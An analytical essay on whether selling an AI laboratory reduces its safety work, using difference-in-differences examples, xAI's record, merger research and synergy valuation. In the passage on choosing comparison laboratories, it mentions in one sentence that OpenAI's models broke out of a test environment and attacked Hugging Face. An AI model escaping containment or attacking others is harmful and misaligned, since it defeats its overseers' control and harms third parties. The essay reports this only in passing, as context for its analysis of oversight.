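OpenAI says it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents. OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing power used during development by about 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber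 Threshold*. The figure matches OpenAI's 2023 pledge by coincidence, since that pledge was to researchers working on a long-term problem and the monitoring covers models OpenAI is building now.

One recent promise at OpenAI shrank within about two months. In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI announced the programme in November with four chosen organisations. A safety researcher told Boise State Public Radio that only two of them seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic have fallen short of full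 employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

If a buyer had taken over OpenAI in October, many people would probably have blamed the buyer for the narrower programme, and might equally have credited it with the pause in training.

### Comparing two changes

Economists have a standard way of separating a sale's effect from whatever else was happening, called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the sold company changed, measure how much a similar unsold company changed over the same period, and subtract the second change from the first. Suppose two invented laboratories spend the following shares of their budgets on safety:

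| | Before the sale | After the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold laboratory | 12% | 7% | down 5 points |
| Unsold laboratory | 11% | 8% | down 3 points |
| Difference | | | down 2 points |

The comparison suggests that the sale caused two of the five percentage points by which safety's share of the sold laboratory's budget fell. The other three came from pressures that both laboratories faced, such as a race to release products. On this reasoning, the laboratory would have ended up spending 9% of its budget on safety without the sale, instead of 7%. Someone who looked only at the sold laboratory would blame the sale for the whole fall.

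The estimate of two points is right only if the two laboratories' shares would have changed by the same amount without the sale. Nobody can observe whether they would have, but several years of earlier figures help in judging how likely it is. If the sold laboratory's share was already falling faster before anyone made an offer, the estimate is probably too high.

The estimate also depends on whether "moving alike" means losing the same number of percentage points or the same proportion of the original share. The unsold laboratory lost three percentage points, which was 27% of its original share. If the same pressures had also cut the sold laboratory's share by 27%, it would have fallen to 8.7%, and the sale would account for 1.7 points. The two methods give similar results here because the laboratories started with similar shares, but the results would differ greatly if one had started at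 12% and the other at 2%.

Safety spending can also rise while its share of the budget falls. Suppose the sold laboratory's total budget grew from $100 million to $300 million because its new owner was rich, and the safety share fell from 12% to 7%. Safety spending then rose from $12 million to $21 million. If the laboratory would have had the same $300 million on its own, it would have spent 9% of that, or $27 million, on safety, so the sale reduced safety spending by $6 million a year. But if it could have raised only $200 million on its own, it would have spent $18 million, so the sale increased safety spending by $3 million. The sale would have made no difference to safety spending if the independent budget had been about $233 million.

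The view that safety promises lapse after a sale and the view that a large owner protects safety can both be right about the same deal, because safety's share of spending can fall while the amount spent on it rises. Which figure matters depends on the work. A fixed set of tests for whether a model helps with biological weapons costs much the same whatever else the laboratory spends, so the amount is the better guide. Monitoring thousands of AI agents costs more as their number grows, so a falling share is a real warning there.

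Real figures are much harder to interpret than the invented ones. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also cautioned that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people.

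A new owner could easily raise the reported share of safety work by more than two percentage points by counting the shared work as safety, without changing what anyone did. Any comparison therefore needs the same definition of safety work before and after the sale, and preferably more than one week of data.

Choosing an unsold laboratory for comparison is just as difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious candidates, but each has had its own upheavals. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, weeks before the reported closure of the preparedness team. According to Constantin, OpenAI described the reorganisation as streamlining before a stock-market listing. Anthropic floated its shares in November. Neither company was sold in the sense used here, but preparing to please shareholders may put some of the same pressure on safety budgets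 as a new owner would. If so, subtracting the change at either company from the change at an acquired one would remove part of the effect being measured.

Investors don't always object to caution, though. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, WPXI reported. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons, so this is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, but they clearly did not punish it severely.

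Laboratories also influence one another's safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the same thing could happen in reverse. If a sold laboratory cut its testing to release models faster, its rivals might cut theirs to keep up. Comparing the laboratory with its rivals would then show little difference, and the sale would look harmless even though it had started the decline.

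### xAI before and after its two deals

The purchase of xAI is a poor test of whether a sale causes safety work to shrink, mainly because xAI did so little of that work beforehand. It looks like the best test available because a developer with published safety commitments became part of a much larger company.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form of company that must consider the public good as well as its shareholders' returns. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, ten months before it combined with the social network X and nearly two years before SpaceX bought it. The sale to SpaceX therefore did not cause the loss of that status, although a comparison of xAI in 2023 with xAI in 2026 could suggest that it did.

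xAI released a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It merged with X at the end of March and missed the deadline in May. In July it released the Grok 4 model without a safety report, and researchers at rival laboratories publicly criticised the omission. In August it published a finished framework and a report on Grok 4.

xAI's safety publications are weak evidence of whether the X deal hurt or helped safety. xAI missed its May deadline for a framework, but by the end of August it had more published safety documents than before the deal, so the conclusion depends on the date chosen. A company that has promised a framework and faces public criticism for not publishing one may well do so eventually, whoever owns it.

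xAI had very few safety staff before SpaceX acquired it. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. CNN had reported in January that three employees with safety responsibilities had left in the preceding weeks. Quartz cited a report that xAI was losing about $1 billion a month. Paying three people $1 million a year each would have cost 0.025% of that.

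A laboratory that devotes a small fraction of 1% of its budget to safety cannot lose five percentage points after a sale, however careless its buyer is, while one that devotes 12% can. Even if xAI's share had fallen to zero under SpaceX, a difference-in-differences comparison with Anthropic could still have found that the sale improved safety, because Anthropic's larger share could have fallen by more points in a bad year. xAI's loosely worded framework creates a similar difficulty, because it contained few promises that SpaceX could break.

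Within two weeks of the purchase, The Verge quoted a former employee describing safety at xAI as a dead organisation. The former employee was mostly describing conditions that had developed before the deal, although the timing makes them sound like a result of it.

In January 2026, 35 state attorneys general urged xAI to do more to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexual images of children, and of real people without their consent. California's attorney general demanded that the company stop, and xAI said it had introduced new restrictions. Because these restrictions came before the sale, any later fall in such images may be due more to the attorneys general than to SpaceX.

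SpaceX could reasonably be expected to improve safety at xAI because it depends on government contracts worth billions. Quartz describes it as a company used to audits and security clearances that cannot improvise its safety policies. But SpaceX bought xAI while these investigations were under way, and it pitched investors on growth and cheap computing in orbit. Grok was also heading into military networks under xAI's Pentagon contract, which gave SpaceX reasons both to make the product more dependable and to release it quickly.

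California's Senate Bill 53, which makes safety frameworks compulsory, took effect in January 2026, a month before the sale of xAI. If xAI published a better framework in 2026, the cause could therefore be the law rather than the sale. Comparing xAI with other developers covered by the law would partly separate the two effects if the law affected them all similarly, but it probably didn't, because companies that already published detailed frameworks had less to change.

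Musk also controlled xAI before and after both deals. xAI was the buyer when it combined with X, and Musk already controlled SpaceX when it bought xAI. The deals changed the other shareholders, the sources of money and the customers, but they don't fit the lapse view, which is about promises that pass to someone who never made them. xAI's record is thus mostly evidence about Musk's priorities. It does not show that a sale ruined a careful laboratory or that sales do no harm.

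A fairer comparison would use a developer that also started with a tiny safety team but stayed independent. Even then, it would cover only two companies, and ordinary differences between them could hide any effect of ownership.

### What happens in other industries

Researchers who study acquisitions in other industries have data on hundreds or thousands of deals. Their main difficulty is that buyers choose their targets. If buyers tend to choose companies that have already done their best research, research will decline after the purchase whatever the buyer does.

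*Firm Boundaries Matter* (2014), by the economist Amit Seru, compares companies bought by firms in other lines of business with companies whose takeovers fell through for reasons unrelated to their research. Both groups had attracted a buyer, so the failed deals give some idea of how the purchased companies would have fared alone. After the deals, the purchased companies produced fewer and less original patents than the others, mainly because their inventors became less productive, not because inventors left. The effect was stronger where headquarters more actively moved money between divisions.

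This is good evidence that a sale itself can damage research. The mechanism also fits what happened at DeepMind, where researchers had to compete with Google's products for chips. SpaceX's purchase of xAI also combined different lines of business, but Microsoft's deal with Inflection did not.

However, patents are a poor measure of safety work. A team that tests a model for dangerous abilities produces reports and objections, and its most valuable result may be a decision not to launch. Seru also found that the buyers shifted some research into alliances and joint ventures with other firms, so the decline at the purchased companies overstates the total loss of research. A buyer could likewise move safety work from the acquired laboratory to its own staff, which is a reason to look at the whole corporate group and not only the laboratory.

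Seru's method would be hard to repeat in AI because it relies on takeovers that failed by accident, and there are few failed takeovers to study. In February 2025, a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, and OpenAI's board refused. A board may refuse because of how it expects the bidder to run the company, so such a refusal can't be treated as accidental.

In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects to test whether buyers were more likely to abandon purchased projects that competed with their own products. They counted two drugs as overlapping if they treated the same condition in the same way. Purchased projects that overlapped with the buyer's own were about 23% less likely to continue than those that did not. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that in 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions they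 studied, the buyer's aim was to shut down a future competitor.

Comparing purchased projects with other purchased projects is a strength, because it removes the general disruption that any acquisition causes and leaves the effect of the buyer's motive. The estimate also implies that well over 90% of the deals were not of this kind.

The drug study's finding applies fairly well to competing AI products, since a company with a successful chatbot has little reason to keep paying for a second one. It applies less well to safety teams, which do not compete with the buyer for customers. A buyer might close an acquired safety team because it already has one, which could be a sensible saving if the remaining team takes on the work. It might also close the team because the team's findings delay profitable launches, but the drug study is only a loose analogy for that case. Outsiders would struggle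 to tell which reason applied. Researchers can see when a drug project stops because clinical trials leave a public record, and most of AI developers' safety work leaves nothing comparable.

Staff departures are easier to observe. In *Predictable Exodus* (2018), J. Daniel Kim used US census records to compare employees who joined a company when it bought their high-technology start-up with similar people whom such buyers had hired in the usual way. In the first year, 33% of the acquired employees left, compared with 12% of the regular hires. Kim argues that this is because regular hires chose their employer, while most acquired employees had no say in who bought them.

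Of the three studies, Kim's probably applies most directly to AI laboratories, because safety commitments depend so much on particular people. The effect could be larger for safety staff. Amodei says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and people who chose an employer for that reason may leave quickly if a buyer ends the practice. Kim's figures may overstate departures after a licence-and-hire deal like Inflection's, because each employee can refuse the buyer's offer, a choice that employees in his acquired start-ups mostly lacked.

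Kim's 21-point gap is between acquired employees and the buyer's other recruits, so it doesn't quite measure the effect of a sale either. Measuring that effect at an AI developer would require an estimate of how many people would have left if it had stayed independent. That number may be high. OpenAI lost both leaders of its superalignment team in 2024 and its head of safety systems in 2026 without being bought.

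xAI's safety team is so small that the sale's effect on it is hard to detect. If each person leaves independently, a three-person team has a 32% chance of losing at least one member in a year at Kim's ordinary rate, and a 70% chance at Kim's rate for acquired staff. One resignation would be weak evidence that the sale had driven anyone out. The effect would be easier to detect in a team of 60, which would lose about 20 people at the acquired-staff rate and about seven at the ordinary rate.

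## How claims of cost savings and revenue are tested

A buyer's forecast of savings, like a shrinking safety team, is hard to assess because it has to be compared with what the developer would have done without the sale. Investors and competition authorities both have to estimate this. Investors want to know whether the deal will earn back its price, while authorities want to know whether the merger will harm customers, so a saving that satisfies an investor can be irrelevant to an authority.

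### How an investor values a claim

In a hypothetical deal, a buyer announces that acquiring an AI developer will save $500 million a year in years 3, 4 and 5. Combining the companies will cost $300 million now, for things like moving software and ending leases early.

Simple addition gives a gain of $1.2 billion, but money that arrives in three years is worth less than money today, because the buyer could invest today's money in the meantime. Investors therefore discount future sums. At a rate of 10%, they divide each sum by 1.1 for every year of waiting, so $500 million is worth $376 million today if it arrives in year 3, $342 million in year 4 and $310 million in year 5. Subtracting the $300 million from the total of $1,028 million leaves about $728 million, the value of the claim as the buyer announced it.

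The investor then asks what would have happened without the deal. Suppose $200 million of the yearly saving comes from falling chip prices. The developer would have saved that under any owner, so the deal didn't cause it. Another $100 million comes from cutting safety testing, which makes the product worse. Excluding both amounts leaves $200 million a year.

| $ million | As announced | After testing |
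|---|---|---|
| Saving per year, years 3 to 5 | 500 | 200 |
| Value today of those savings | 1,028 | 411 |
| Costs paid now | 300 | 300 |
| Net value today | 728 | 111 |

The yearly saving has fallen by 60%, but the net value has fallen by 85%, because the buyer still pays the full $300 million.

Even the $111 million depends on everything going to plan. If the savings start a year late and still end in year 5, the deal loses $39 million. If there is a three-in-four chance of the full savings and a one-in-four chance of none, the expected gain is only about $8 million. An investor can allow for such risks by lowering the forecast or raising the discount rate, but doing both for the same risk counts it twice.

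The last step is to compare the result with the premium, which is the amount the buyer paid above the developer's value as an independent company. With a premium of $400 million, the buyer would expect to gain $328 million on the announced figures but would actually lose $289 million. The savings would be real but smaller than the premium paid to the developer's former shareholders. For a publicly listed company, the share price before any rumour of a bid gives a rough idea of its independent value. Most AI developers have had no such price, so outsiders have to rely on something like the last funding round.

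A buyer that has paid too high a premium has a strong reason to look for further cuts, and a safety team is easy to cut because it earns no revenue of its own.

### Revenue, and revenue from the owner

Cost savings are easier to check than extra revenue. Managers can cancel a lease or close an office themselves, and the accounts will show that they did. Extra revenue depends on customers, who may not want the product, and on rivals, who may cut their prices in response. Sales of AI services have also been growing quickly, so a rise after a deal may be unrelated to it.

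A revenue forecast also has to be converted to profit before it can be compared with a cost saving. Suppose a buyer expects another $100 million a year in revenue from selling the developer's coding assistant to its existing customers. If $30 million of that replaces sales of the buyer's own assistant, only $70 million is new. If computing power and support cost 60 cents per dollar of new sales, the added profit is $28 million.

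Related-party revenue, which here means what the developer earns from its new owner, should be counted separately because it can rise without any gain to the group as a whole. If the owner starts paying the developer $80 million a year to use its models, the developer's revenue and the owner's costs both rise by $80 million, and the two cancel out in the group's combined accounts. The group gains only if the arrangement replaces something more expensive. For example, if the owner used to pay an outside supplier $80 million for work that the developer can do for $50 million, the group saves $30 million. That saving is a cost synergy, and reporting the $80 million as a revenue synergy would overstate the gain.

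The owner also sets the price it pays for a subsidiary's services, as Google does with DeepMind, so the subsidiary's profit may be a poor guide to whether outsiders would buy them. A careful investor excludes sales to the owner from the revenue forecast, looks at what outside customers pay, and values the internal work at what it would cost to buy elsewhere.

### What competition authorities will count

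Authorities weigh efficiencies only when a merger seems likely to harm competition, and most mergers, including Microsoft's deal with Inflection, don't. So an approval doesn't mean that an authority believed the buyer's figures.

When a merger could harm competition, the American, European and British authorities apply much the same test to its claimed benefits. The benefits must be merger-specific and verifiable, reach customers, and not come from weaker competition.

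An authority's test for whether a benefit is merger-specific is stricter than an investor's baseline. Under the British rules, set out in the CMA's *Merger efficiencies*, a benefit does not count if the companies could realistically have achieved it in another way, such as by growing on their own, hiring staff or signing a licence. Some companies and advisers wanted the regulator to ask only what would have happened without the merger. The CMA's *Summary of responses to the consultation* (2026) rejects this because an alternative can be feasible and commercially sensible even if the companies would not have chosen it.

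Suppose the remaining $200 million a year in the invented deal comes from moving the developer's work into the buyer's half-empty data centres. An investor counts all of it, because the companies had no plans to share the data centres. But if the developer could have rented the same space under an ordinary contract, the CMA might not credit any of the saving to the merger.

When verifying claims, the CMA gives more weight to material that a company produced in the normal course of business, such as board papers and cost data, than to analysis written for the regulator. It also looks at whether the companies achieved similar savings in earlier mergers.

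Whether a saving reaches customers depends partly on which kind of cost falls. If each chatbot answer takes less money to compute, the company earns more on each extra sale, which gives it a reason to lower its price and sell more. Closing a second head office gives it no such reason, although the CMA accepts that such savings can sometimes encourage investment. Competition after the merger also matters, because a company with few rivals can keep most of what it saves.

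Benefits that come from weaker competition do not count, because a company that has bought its rival may find it profitable to produce less and charge more. Its costs would then fall only because it was supplying customers with less.

#### The rules at the end of 2026

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department set out the rules in their 2023 Merger Guidelines, which Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, still uses. The merging companies cannot rely on their own predictions as evidence of a benefit, and the benefit must prevent the harm to competition within a short time. Savings from imposing worse terms on suppliers or workers do not count, and no efficiency can justify a merger that may tend to create a monopoly. PYMNTS (2024) noted that an earlier draft stated a general preference for companies growing on their own, but the final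 version limits this preference to concentrated markets.

The European Union is replacing its guidelines on mergers between competitors, which date from 2004. The European Commission published a draft on 30 April 2026 and planned to finish it in the last quarter of the year. Maggiolino's *Winning the Next Round* (2026) still treated it as a draft on 27 November, and Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Draft Merger Guidelines* gives early 2027 as a possible adoption date.

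The draft invites companies to present a "theory of benefit" alongside the Commission's theory of harm. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because Noerr's *Draft EU merger guidelines* points out that the underlying test is the same as before. Cornerstone Research's *Merger Guidelines* (2026) compares the draft with the American rules and finds the draft more open to efficiencies, including better sustainability and more resilient supply chains, but warns that companies may struggle to prove them.

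An early case supports that warning. Airbus and Air France set up a joint venture to maintain parts for the A350 airliner, which the European Commission calls the first example of the renewed role of efficiencies. The Commission found it plausible at first sight that the claimed savings depended on the joint venture and would benefit consumers, but it could not verify this during its initial investigation. It still approved the venture without conditions.

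Britain has already changed its guidance for cases whose formal first-phase investigation began on or after 3 September 2026. The CMA kept its existing framework but explained it in more detail. Benefits must strengthen competition in the market where the harm would occur, and they must be timely, likely and large enough to prevent that harm. The CMA accepts that gains from combining research may take several years, but it discounts them, as an investor would. It can consider benefits in other markets only when it decides whether to investigate further or what remedies to require.

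### Why cutting safety testing is no efficiency

Safety testing is part of what a developer sells, because a customer who buys a tested model is paying for some assurance about how it will behave. A new owner that automates the tests and finds the same faults for $100 million a year less has become more efficient. If it saves the money by stopping the tests, it is selling a worse product, although customers may not notice for some time.

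The EU draft fits this reasoning because its definition of market power, which Mondaq reproduces, covers the ability to profit from reducing quality below competitive levels as well as from raising prices. The same logic applies to the British rule against counting savings from lower output, although that rule doesn't mention quality.

Competition law protects customers, but safety testing also protects people who are not customers. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model. A competition authority would probably refuse to count the $100 million as an efficiency, but it would have no obvious reason to block a merger because of that danger.

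The $100 million saved by weakening testing is real cash, and counting it raises the tested value of the invented deal from $111 million to $317 million. An investor has a financial reason to leave it out only if the cut is likely to cost the company money. For example, if weaker testing raised the yearly chance of a $2 billion loss from lawsuits and departing customers by five percentage points, the expected loss would equal the saving. But if the harm falls on people who cannot sue, the company may never pay for it, and the cut will look like a success to investors reading the accounts.

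### Whether forecast savings arrive

Researchers rarely see a buyer's internal forecasts, so few studies compare them with what happened. *Where Mergers Go Wrong* (2004), by Scott Christofferson, Robert McNish and Diane Sias of the consulting firm McKinsey, is an exception. In almost 70% of the mergers in their database, buyers fell short of the extra revenue they had expected. They did better on costs, but in about a quarter of cases they overestimated the savings by at least 25%. With a 25% overestimate, the invented deal would save $160 million a year instead of $200 million, and its net value would fall from $111 million to $29 million. The figures are old and come from a firm that sells advice on mergers, but one would expect buyers to predict savings better than revenue, because managers have more control over costs.

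Most other studies measure what happened to companies after mergers, regardless of what the buyers had forecast. In *Evidence for the Effects of Mergers on Market Power and Efficiency* (2016), Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce used detailed data on American factories in many industries. A factory that raises its prices earns more per worker and can look more productive than it is, so they estimated productivity separately from markups (how far prices exceed costs). They then compared acquired factories with others before and after the deals. They found that markups rose on average, but found little evidence that productivity did. They also found little evidence that owners had moved production to better factories or cut administrative work.

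This is strong evidence against assuming that mergers usually make production more efficient. Some mergers may still have done so even if the average one did not, and an AI developer, whose main costs are chips and researchers, differs a lot from a factory.

A study by Joel Stiebale and Florian Szücs, published by the European Commission in September 2026, examined what happens to research after companies merge. It linked merging companies and their rivals to patent records and company accounts, and compared them with similar firms. The study covered almost 4,000 mergers that the Commission had authorised since 1990, according to *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation* (Barbini and Renié, 2026). Over the five years after a merger, patents weighted by how often others cite them fell by about 18%, both at the merging companies and at their rivals. Markups and profits rose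 by about 3% to 5%.

Barbini and Renié, writing for a European consumer organisation, conclude that the efficiencies never appeared. The markup figures alone do not show that, because a markup also rises when costs fall and prices stay the same. The mergers may have produced some savings that the companies kept. The difference hardly matters to customers, but it would matter a great deal to an investor. An earlier literature review for the Commission by Haucap and Stiebale found that when competitors merge, the effects on things other than price tend to add to the harm from higher prices. Stiebale worked on both, so they are not fully independent.

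Costs did fall when Miller and Coors, the second- and third-largest brewers in the United States, combined their American operations in 2008. Coors had been shipping beer long distances from a few breweries, and the merger let it brew in Miller's plants, closer to many of its customers. *Efficiencies Brewed* (2015), by Orley Ashenfelter, Daniel Hosken and Matthew Weinberg, used retail sales records to compare regions where the merger would shorten deliveries a lot with regions where it would mainly reduce competition. It estimated that the loss of competition raised prices by about 2% on average, and that lower costs reduced them by nearly the same amount.

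Even this success left the average drinker paying about the same as before, and later work was less favourable. Weinberg and Nathan Miller, in *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture* (2017), found that prices rose abruptly after the deal at both the merged company and its largest rival, Anheuser-Busch. They estimated that prices were 6% to 8% higher than if the brewers had kept competing as before. Both studies could be right, because comparing regions does not reveal a price rise common to all of them.

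The brewers' saving was unusually easy to predict because anyone could have used a map to work out, before the deal closed, how much shorter the deliveries would be. It is nearly as easy to predict the saving from moving a developer's computing work to cheaper data centres, but much harder to predict whether two research teams will make discoveries faster together.

### Do authorities ask for too much proof?

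Companies have complained for years that authorities give efficiencies too little credit, and the European record supports them. The Commission has never approved a merger on the ground that efficiencies outweighed a harm to competition it had identified, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Merging for Competitiveness*. ERT (2026), which represents large European companies, argues that the three conditions in the guidelines do not appear as a test in the merger regulation, and that legislators meant to invite efficiency claims without demanding excessive evidence.

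The ITIF, an American think tank, objects to another part of the EU draft, under which benefits are less likely to outweigh the harm when the merged company has a lot of market power. It wants authorities to weigh benefits against harm regardless of the company's position. This is reasonable insofar as a saving of $200 million is the same size in any market, but a dominant company has less reason to share the saving with customers, so its market power affects how much they benefit.

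The case for accepting more efficiency claims is strongest for research, where the gains are uncertain and slow to appear but may be large. The consultancy Oxera reviewed more than 450 academic publications for the European Commission. Mondaq's *Dynamic Effects In Merger Control* lists the ways Oxera found that a merger can help innovation, including by giving a company that is short of money the means to invest. A rich owner rescuing a laboratory that cannot afford its research would be an example. Oxera still wants such benefits to be verifiable and specific to the merger, with stronger proof where the likely harm is greater.

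The usual reply is that companies seldom try hard to prove their claims. Copenhagen Economics (2026), a consultancy, concedes that merging companies often describe their deals as good for competition but have presented significant evidence of efficiencies in relatively few cases. Merging companies also hold most of the information, so it makes sense for them to have to produce it. And if authorities had been blocking many beneficial mergers, the mergers they allowed should look better than the European results suggest. However, nobody can measure the savings from a deal that never happened, and those results are weak evidence about any particular merger that an authority blocked.

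The critics have won some smaller points. The CMA's draft would have given more weight to documents written before a company had considered the merger. That would have disadvantaged most synergy estimates, since companies make them only when they have a deal in mind. The final version dropped this preference. The CMA also removed a statement that customers are always better off when companies find an alternative to merging.

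An authority can also require a company to deliver a promised benefit if it finds the benefit plausible but doubts the company will follow through. When the mobile networks Vodafone and Three merged in Britain, the CMA thought their promised investment could strengthen competition but doubted they would complete it. It approved the merger after they made the investment plan a binding commitment, as JD Supra's *A more flexible approach?* explains. The CMA could insist on this only because the merger threatened competition, so a buyer with no competing product could make the same promise without being required to keep it.

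## What became of efficiency and revenue promises in AI deals

In July 2016, DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy Google used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. No regulator was holding Google to a savings target at the time. The saving was real, but it applied only to cooling, which uses a small part of a data centre's electricity.

### Cooling Google's data centres

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the team trained neural networks to predict a data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) from data that thousands of sensors had already collected, such as temperatures and pump speeds. PUE is the total energy a building uses divided by the energy its computers use, so a perfect score is 1. Other networks predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings stayed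 within safe limits.

The team tested the system in one working data centre by turning its recommendations on and off. Efficiency improved when they were on and worsened as soon as they were turned off. This is a cleaner test than the Streams comparison of two hospitals, because the building and its equipment stayed the same. But Evans and Gao published a graph of only one day, which they called typical. They also described the saving both as "up to" 40% and as a consistent 40%, which are different claims.

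Evans and Gao put the same saving at 15% of the site's PUE overhead, which is all the energy that doesn't go to the computers. They gave no percentage for the whole site, but we can estimate one. If the computers use 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12, the PUE is 1.12, roughly what Google was reporting for its data centres at the time. Saving 15% of 12 units is 1.8 units, or 1.6% of the site's 112. At a less efficient site with a PUE of 1.5, the same 15% would save 5% of the site's energy.

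People retelling the story tend to miss this distinction. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported the test at one site as a 15% improvement in overall PUE across Google's global fleet. A 15% cut in a PUE of 1.12 would give 0.95, which is impossible because a building can't use less energy than the computers inside it.

It is also unclear how much of the saving Google owed to buying DeepMind. Google had begun applying machine learning to its cooling two years earlier, and DeepMind's researchers joined the work only in the months before the announcement, so Google's own engineers might have achieved some of the saving without them. Google was also getting about 3.5 times as much computing from each unit of energy as it had five years before. At that average pace, Google would have gained as much in a little over three weeks as the cooling software saved in the example.

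In 2018 the two companies let the software control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that operators had found the recommendations too much work to carry out by hand. The new system read the sensors every five minutes, chose settings and sent them to the data centre, where a local system checked them before applying them. By August it was managing the cooling at several sites, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

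Gamble and Gao reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier 40% saving because they were measured differently. They compared the energy needed for each unit of cooling with past performance, so other changes at the sites could have contributed. The developer kept the system within narrow limits, giving up some savings for reliability, and operators could take back control at any time. The developer therefore put safety ahead of efficiency in this case, though Google had its own reasons to keep its servers from overheating.

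All of these figures come from Google and DeepMind, and neither announcement gave the saving in money or in total electricity.

DeepMind also hoped to save energy outside Google. In 2017 it was talking to National Grid, which ran much of Britain's electricity network, about predicting peaks in supply and demand so that the grid could use more renewable power. A spokesperson said the talks were in the "very earliest stages" and had produced no concrete proposals (IT Pro's *DeepMind discusses AI with the National Grid*). The talks don't seem to have led to a working system, but DeepMind had not committed to anything, so they are weak evidence about whether it keeps its promises.

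### DeepMind's income from Alphabet

DeepMind's accounts seem to show a loss-making laboratory becoming a profitable business within a year. It made a profit of £44 million in 2020 after a loss in 2019, according to its *Directors' Report* for 2020. The table adds figures from its 2021 and 2022 reports and its 2024 accounts.

| Year | Turnover (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
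| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 174 |

DeepMind gave no specific reason for the 2020 jump, and IT Pro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* mentioned a suggestion of creative accounting. A simpler explanation is that Google replaced the forgiven loans with higher fees.

The fees include a profit margin. DeepMind's turnover was about 10% higher than its administrative expenses in 2023 and about 19% higher in 2024. At the 2023 ratio, the 2024 fees would have been about £100 million lower, and operating profit about £115 million instead of £217 million. The higher margin therefore explains how profit rose even though turnover fell. British accounting rules let DeepMind leave out details of its dealings with other Alphabet companies, so outsiders can't see which of them paid for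 what.

DeepMind also paid its parent company a dividend of £175 million in 2023, more than it earned that year.

DeepMind's accounts show how much Google pays for research through the British subsidiary, but not what that research is worth. If DeepMind's software lowers an electricity bill or Gemini attracts subscribers, the gain appears in Google's accounts, not DeepMind's. The filings also seem to cover only part of the laboratory, since the directors reported that the 2023 merger with Google Brain had no impact on the company's operations.

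### SpaceX's forecast of cheap computing in orbit

On 2 February 2026, Musk estimated that space would become the cheapest place for AI computing "within 2 to 3 years" (Fortune, 2026), or between February 2028 and February 2029.

SpaceX's *Starmind*, a page about the company's planned AI satellite, describes an orbit where solar panels are always in sunlight and heat radiates away without chillers or fans. The main disadvantage of computing in space is having to launch the computers, then launch replacements when the satellites wear out.

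SpaceX expects its satellite to supply 70 kilowatts of computing per ton. If launching costs $1,000 a kilogram and a satellite lasts five years, launch adds about $2,900 a year for each kilowatt. On Earth, a kilowatt running all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $700 at 8 cents each. With the other assumptions unchanged, a rough estimate is that launching would have to cost less than $245 a kilogram to be cheaper than the electricity it replaced, before counting the cost of building the satellite.

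SpaceX's launch costs are well above that price. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of its share prospectus, SpaceX put 2,213 tonnes into orbit on 170 launches in 2025, or about 13 tonnes a launch. It says a launch now costs "in the tens of millions" of dollars. Even at $20 million a launch, that is about $1,500 a kilogram.

The company's answer is Starship, a much larger rocket that it intends to reuse completely. It told investors that AI satellites at scale need full reuse to be "economically compelling". It expected to start deploying them "as early as 2028", leaving at most about 13 months before Musk's deadline for them to become the cheapest source of AI computing. SpaceX's page about the satellite puts the start in late 2027.

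The prospectus lists many other risks. SpaceX had never operated AI computing in orbit. Its engineers could not easily repair or upgrade the hardware, so a failed component might mean a permanent loss of capacity. The satellites would wear out before the computers on board, so SpaceX would have to scrap working equipment. SpaceX also needed approval for as many as a million satellites, and far more chips than it could get. It plans to make some chips itself, but neither Tesla nor Intel is obliged to stay in the project.

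In an earlier draft, SpaceX had warned that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability". The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) notes that American law requires such warnings and that they protect a company from lawsuits. Lawyers therefore tend to list every danger they can think of, so the warnings don't show that SpaceX privately disbelieved Musk. The statement about reuse is more informative because it sets a condition outsiders can check.

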